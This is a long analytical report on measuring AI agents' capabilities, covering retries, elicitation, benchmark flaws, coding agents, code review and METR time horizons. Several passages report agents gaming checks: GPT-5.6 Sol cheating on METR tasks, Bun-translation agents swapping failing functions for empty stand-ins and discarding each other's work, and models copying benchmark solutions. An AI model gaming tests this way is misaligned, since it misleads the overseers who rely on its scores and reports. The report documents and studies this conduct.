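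Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Each task may have a constant risk per minute, which is high for some tasks and low for others. Agents fail almost all the long high-risk tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from low-risk ones, and the average success curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish this effect from a risk that falls during the task. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models in an older set of results. That finding rests on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify, and in a newer set it depends on which source of human completion times is used.

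The dispute matters a lot for extrapolating from short tasks to long ones. But on any of these accounts, a score on single answers is a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a long job.

### Correcting mistakes, and compounding them

The steps are probably not independent, because an agent can notice and repair a mistake. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right has a 19 percent chance of finishing 32 steps. If it repairs half its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate rises to 97.5 percent and its chance of finishing rises to 44 percent.

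METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them. The models still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information.

An agent's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they stay in the text it works from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on a benchmark for general assistants, 33 percent on one for online shopping and 48 percent on one for simulated household tasks. People made these estimates by reading the runs, and the paper notes that judging whether a given step was correct is partly subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It suggests that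 runs tend to either go fine or fail catastrophically, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the catastrophic failures.

Feedback helps most in coding and hacking, where an attempt clearly works or fails. In research, an experiment can produce a wrong number that looks right, so an automated researcher may carry the mistake into its conclusions.

### Trying again

An unreliable agent can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success and many copies of the agent can try at once. If an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so at least one succeeds 83 percent of the time.

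Here too the result depends on whether attempts are independent. If an agent has a 30 percent chance on each of ten tasks, five independent attempts at each would be enough to solve about eight of them. If it always solves the same three and fails the rest, more attempts add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

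On *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for visual software development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved 10 of the 29, or 34.5 percent, on all three attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt had been independent and equal to its first-attempt score, it would have solved only about 5 percent on all three. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.4 percent on all three. Reporting only the share of tasks solved at least once would partly hide this difference in consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring consistency separately for this reason, along with how much an agent's steps and costs vary between runs.

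Retries help some agents more than others. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and some of the four on another 44, so it solved 182 at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on only 132 tasks but some of the four on another 66, so it solved 198 at least once. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 tasks, though none of them alone solved more than 198. An estimate based on one model may therefore understate what someone with access to several could do.

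Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that more attempts make a good one more likely to appear but no easier to identify. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews evidence that common selection methods stop improving well before they find all the correct answers among the attempts, and that faulty software tests limit the gain from retrying. This is a minor problem for an intruder, who can see whether they have gained access, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. It is a much bigger problem in research, where checking a candidate may take longer than producing it.

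Repetition also makes rare accidents likely. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 independent runs. A chatbot with millions of users makes rare errors too, but a person usually has the chance to ignore them.

### One model, very different scores

How well an agent performs also depends on elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects some early examples. Meta reported success rates of 5 and 24 percent on two kinds of memory flaw in software, and Google's Project Zero team raised these to 100 and 76 percent with straightforward changes to the agent. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-4o's published score was at most 40 percent, but other researchers reached 92 percent with the same model after five weeks' work.

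Petrov and Volkov, who work at the non-profit Palisade Research, then offered outside teams $7,500 in prizes for a contest of 20 hacking puzzles. They chose puzzles expecting an AI agent to solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another only 17. A week later, one of Palisade's own agents, which had also solved 19, solved only 5 of 62 puzzles in a larger contest. About two-thirds of those puzzles required contact with an outside machine, which the agent's scaffold was not built for, so anyone who saw only the second result would have badly underestimated the agent.

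The models in those contests are long out of date, but token limits in testing now cause a similar problem. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI finds that models reach a fixed limit first on the longest tasks. A model may then fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because it lacks the ability. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one.

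In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator. Bengio and colleagues also mention reports that outsiders used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Such gains can come after release without any change to the model, and its score as a chatbot does little to predict them.

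### What general scores can predict

General ability still matters, because dangerous abilities tend to rise with it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, into one capability score. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared it with the models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge.

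The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues report them as negative because they count ignorance of these subjects as safer.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. In 2024, then, a model's scores on ordinary exams predicted fairly accurately how much dangerous knowledge it had.

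Knowing about hacking is not the same as doing it, but later studies that cover a wider range of tasks also find a strong common factor. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, some of them agentic, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. Many models have taken several of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI can use the overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others and put all the models on one scale.

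Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the figure at 79.4 percent for frontier models.

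Comparing models from different years inflates these correlations, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Epoch AI says this helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task agents can complete, even though current models differ on that measure. So general scores are good for distinguishing generations of models but less useful for comparing rival models released in the same month.

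Whether a general score can warn of hacking ability also depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one main dimension that held about half the variation in scores, and a weaker second one that it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models high on Claudiness were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The main dimension may reflect a single underlying ability, or it may appear because developers work on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. The post describes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer could train a system that hacks far better than its general score suggests.

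General scores are much worse at predicting what a system will choose to do. Sehwag and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their models' tendency to pick the harmful tool and the models' ratings in a popular contest where people vote for the better chat response. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found no solid evidence of a single safety factor across the 18 models it compared.

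### Harm that needs no agent

Persuasion can work through conversation alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text chats with an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. Against professional canvassers, the lead was 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

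The advantage seems to come from the speed and volume of the AI's messages. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger for that long. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a persuasive system still has to reach people. An agent that could find audiences and keep thousands of conversations going would help with that, so agency would add to the danger even though a chatbot can sway a single reader without it.

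A user also doesn't need an agent to apply expert knowledge of weapons if they can do the rest of the work themselves, like the state with a nuclear industry in Musheno's example. That state's trained staff could catch many of the errors that Hong's novices were likely to miss. For such a user, the quality of a single answer may be what matters.

The claim that agentic abilities matter more is strongest for computer work that gives clear feedback, which includes coding, hacking and parts of AI research. General scores are a sensible way to choose which new models deserve expensive tests, but they cannot replace tests of the agent itself, with a good scaffold, a large budget and repeated runs. The claim fails for persuasion and weapons advice, because an answer in an ordinary chat can be dangerous, and a developer that watched only its agents would miss it.

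## What does writing and running code make possible?

The first AI coding tools only suggested code, and a programmer had to run it and deal with the result. An agent that can also run code can test its own work, check what is installed on the computer, build tools it lacks, and act on anything the computer can reach.

According to *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The models also improved in that period, so the ability to run code may explain only part of the rise.

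### A small repair, turn by turn

Suppose a choir in Manchester rehearses every week at 19:30, but its web page has shown 18:30 since the clocks went forward in March. A member gives a coding agent access to the page's folder and asks it to fix the time.

The agent first reads the program and finds that the page stores times in UTC, the world's reference time, and prints them unchanged. British winter time equals UTC, so the fault shows only in summer. Next the agent runs the program's tests, which all pass because they contain only January dates. So it writes a short script that prints the displayed time of all 52 rehearsals in the year, and sees that 30 are an hour early.

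The agent then adds an hour to every rehearsal time and runs the script again. This corrects the 30 summer rehearsals but makes the 22 winter ones wrong. The agent removes the extra hour and uses a standard function that looks up the correct time zone for each date. The program crashes because the computer lacks the time-zone data. The agent downloads the missing package, and all 52 rehearsals show 19:30. Finally, it adds a July date to the tests, runs them and stops.

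A model that could only write code might have suggested the time-zone function at once, and the page would have crashed. But to finish the job, the agent had to download and run a package written by a stranger. If the password for the choir's email account was in the same folder, both the agent and the package could have read it.

### Training on results that a computer can check

Programmers built automatic checks for code long before AI systems could write it. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects many mistakes, and tests catch others. AI developers can use the same checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that led to success more likely.

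To train a model on coding, the developer takes a program with a known fault and tests that pass only once the fault is repaired. Say the model makes eight attempts and two pass. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training strengthens the choices in each passing attempt in proportion to 0.75 (its score minus the average) and weakens those in each failing attempt in proportion to 0.25. If all eight had failed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing, so the developer needs tasks that are hard but that the model can sometimes solve. Because the tests grade the attempts automatically, the developer can repeat this on a very large number of tasks.

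This is probably a major reason coding has advanced so fast, but there are others. The internet holds a huge amount of public code to train on, and AI companies employ programmers and sell to them.

If automatic checking matters this much, skills that can't be checked automatically should improve more slowly. Anthropic's experience partly fits that prediction. The company distinguishes between code that works and code that another engineer can understand and build on, which no test can settle. It considers the evidence clear on whether Claude's code works. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, and roughly equal by mid-2026. Their employer sells the model, but their opinions suggest that the slower skill lags by months rather than permanently. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals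 to pursue.

A model trained on a check learns to pass that check, which may not be the same as doing the job. METR has caught models cheating in its tests, as the next section explains.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, resembles such a training task. It uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code before the fix, but not the tests. To solve a task, its change must pass tests that failed on the old code, without breaking anything that worked before. In 2023 the best model solved about 2 percent of the tasks. OpenAI later had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the top score on that set was 80.9 percent.

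OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 tries. They found that 59.4 percent had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. One test required a function name that the fault report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the fault reports had left out.

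That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If the other tasks were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that. But models could also pass a faulty task if its answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks.

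OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit found that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The top model must therefore have passed broken tasks equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

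The climb from 2 percent is far too large for faulty tests alone to explain, though it is unclear how much of it comes from memorization. A score of 80 percent on either benchmark is now little help in judging which of two strong models programs better.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Memorization was much less of a problem in the translation of Bun, because there was no finished version to memorize. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents in May 2026 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

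Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. None of the resulting code worked at first. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies used as a to-do list. They then worked through Bun's tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

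Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner gives counts for three of them, each with over a million individual checks. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The checks had to be good, because the agents exploited weak ones. When their goal was to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by giving the reviewing copies a stricter rule. Even with all tests passing, the Rust version had 19 known faults that the Zig version did not, all since fixed. In one, a step that always ran in the Zig version ran in the Rust build developers use for debugging, but not in the one users install.

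Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the Rust version of Bun is in real use. He searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. The cost and labour estimates, however, are Sumner's own. A translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines the correct behaviour, and a team designing a new product has no such reference. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions.

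### How much code AI now writes

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says AI generated 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, and that human developers review it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai describes engineers supervising teams of agents instead of prompting for each piece of code. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January 2026, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70 and 90 percent.

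Companies that sell coding tools reported all these figures themselves, and the figures may not measure the same thing. Independent estimates are older and lower. A study of 30 million Python contributions found that programmers in the United States were writing around a third of new functions with AI help by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

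The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Tools for attackers

A criminal who cannot program has to buy hacking tools or hire someone to make them. A coding agent can write such tools, run them on a practice machine and fix what fails. Developers train models to refuse obviously criminal requests, but much of the code an attacker needs has innocent uses. A backup program, for example, also searches for files, encrypts them and sends them elsewhere, so the code alone may not show what the user intends. The danger depends on whether the tools get through real defences, which the section on breaking into networks covers.

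### Agents with real credentials

To be useful, an agent often needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program act on an account. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another on the live system, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. An agent with that much access could also do serious damage, by mistake or because someone tricked it.

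The Bun project had a mild version of this problem. About two minutes into the main translation, the agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner told them not to use those commands, which was enough in this case but relied on the agents to comply. For tests that could overload the machine, he had the operating system limit each agent's memory and processing power. An agent cannot ignore such limits, but they guard only against problems someone has anticipated, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

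An agent with access to code that other people install can do much more widespread damage. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in a shared component, and everyone who installs the component runs that code. Agents have done this too, as a later section describes.

### More code than people can review

Most software teams combine their work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the product. This review is a main defence against mistakes and planted flaws. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a mid-sized software company that pushed hard for AI use. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests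 from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use increased output by 46%. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

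| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. Human approvals without comments stayed at about half of all pull requests, so they made up a growing share of the remaining human reviews.

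Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up repairs did not become more common. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are especially weak evidence about planted flaws, since a competent saboteur would make the program appear to work normally. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the effects as an upper bound, not an industry average.

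Wider surveys give mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-written and other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' work was merged faster.

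Much of the extra code written with AI tools never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more commits (saved changes) than they otherwise would have. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases. Four large app marketplaces saw a moderate rise in new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses.

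Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output (*A*) and human effort (*H*), which means that each is a poor substitute for the other. If the two are given equal weight for illustration, the standard formula for final output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Starting from *A* = *H*, doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited *A* raises it by only 26 percent.

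Attackers may have bottlenecks too, such as choosing victims and collecting ransoms, in which case better coding tools would increase attacks by less than they increase code output. One bottleneck for companies is code review, which catches faults. A company that wants more of the promised gains has a reason to cut review, and the company He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some changes automatically.

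### Whether the checks keep up

Optimists reply that tests, permissions and AI review are improving as well. AI review catches real faults but misses many others. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on its chatbot site, in code that skilled engineers had written. In the Bun project, the reviewing copies of Claude found memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, but neither they nor the tests caught 19 new faults.

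OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Pro coding benchmark allows a rough comparison between AI agents and people. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 249. The largest gap was in weak tests, which let unfinished work pass. The engineers found them in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-led review in only 4.1 percent. OpenAI still considers the agents useful for checks that were once too expensive, and they probably are.

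Using one AI system to check another also works less well if both make the same mistakes. Sumner gave the reviewing copies only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, so that they would judge it afresh. This helps prevent a bad argument from swaying them, but the writer and the reviewers were still the same model. If that model tended to miss certain flaws, or to plant them, adding more copies would be a poor defence.

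## How long can AI systems work without human help?

A company that merges its agents' code without reading it relies on the agents to get the work right by themselves. METR tries to measure how large a job agents can handle alone. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them.

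### From stopwatch to curve

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the length of a task on how long it takes human professionals. METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times its testers took when checking the task.

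Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Software scores the runs. Staff check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated, and their findings can change the score.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the (shorter) length at which it crosses 80 percent. The curve has a simple formula:

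success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half for any value of *b*.

METR estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the success rate on a task of *t* minutes is 1/(1 + (*t*/289)^*b*), then (27/289)^*b* must equal 0.25 to match the 80 percent figure, which makes *b* about 0.58. A 16-hour task is 960 minutes, or 3.3 times the 50 percent horizon, and 3.3^0.58 is about 2. The predicted success rate is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or about a third.

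So Opus 4.5's success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer, with no sudden drop at five hours. On this curve it would finish a third of the tasks that take a person two working days (16 hours), but it would also fail about one five-minute task in twelve. If the curve were steeper, with *b* equal to 1 and the same 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would be 72 minutes instead of 27, and success on 16-hour tasks would drop to 23 percent.

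### Whose hours they are

A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, though people often take it to mean that the model can run for five hours on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run for days on easy work, so its running time is weak evidence of its horizon.

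When METR measures the length of a task, it counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. Many copies of Claude shared the work of translating Bun, so that project is weak evidence that any one of them had a very long horizon. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

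The people that METR times are also new to the project. An eight-hour task on its scale is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours, and someone who knows the code might need far less time.

The 50 percent figure also averages over tasks with different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks GPT-5 always solved could safely leave it alone with some two-hour jobs, but the horizon can't be used to identify those jobs.

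Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

The table shows how the 50 percent horizon grew. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

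| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged suite, METR found that it doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024.

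These values depend a good deal on METR's choices. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, so the change of suite alone made progress look faster. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less. It also reports that results become more sensitive to these assumptions as models solve more of the suite.

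By early 2026, METR's task suite was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to that chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

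### Eleven hours or 270

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, meaning that it got the score without doing the intended work. The 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

The two results differ by a factor of about 25, which is roughly a year and a half of progress if the doubling time is four months.

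It isn't clear whether to score a run as a failure or a success when the model cheated, because that depends on whether it could have done the task honestly. Leaving these runs out would probably bias the result too, since a model may be more inclined to cheat on tasks it finds hard. The usual distinction between capability and propensity fails here because the model's tendency to take shortcuts hides what it can do.

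The shape of the curve makes the disagreement between the 11-hour and 270-hour horizons look larger than it is. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve were as shallow as Opus 4.5's, an 11-hour horizon would mean that it succeeds on about 45 percent of 16-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon that it succeeds on about 84 percent. That is still a large gap, but the suite has only 31 long tasks, so scoring about a dozen of them differently could account for it. A horizon far beyond the longest tasks in the suite is an extrapolation, and a small change in the data can change it greatly.

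METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding on the score. Any cheating they miss still counts as success, so as models get better at finding flaws in a test, an unusually high score becomes harder to trust without reading what the agent did.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the older seven-month rate. The new estimate lies between the two that METR reported in January, for models since 2023 and since 2024. This supports the view that progress has been faster in recent years than over the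 whole period since 2019, but it is not clear evidence that progress accelerated further during 2026.

The new suite includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks provide data for fitting the top end of the curve. METR finds human times hardest to get for these tasks, since someone has to pay a professional for days or weeks of work that has no other use.

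Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement, which matters for research and is hard to score with software. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier, METR rated the best of them "clearly below the bar", and it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently METR's staff may not want to use a design even if it narrowly clears the bar. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. That seems right, because a rating such as "borderline" is not a quantity whose doubling time can be measured.

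The gap between coding and judgement would make sense if much of the progress has come from training on automatically checked results. Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

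### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case that the chart misleads people about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the same day as METR's update, he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how agents perform for their own staff. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, agents at Google can handle tasks of about nine minutes, while the extrapolated horizon is about six hours, or 41 times as long. For OpenAI, the figures are about 16 minutes and nine hours, a 33-fold difference.

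Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. He uses little data from Anthropic, which redacted the most important evidence in METR's separate study of the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports this redaction.

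Part of the gap comes from whose working time is counted. METR measures how long a task takes a capable newcomer, while a task inside OpenAI is probably timed for someone who knows the code. Naam acknowledges this and mentions an estimate that an expert could be as much as ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

Real requests are also sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes fail. These problems lower the 80 percent horizon most. If one request in six were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 96 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such problems and says that the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

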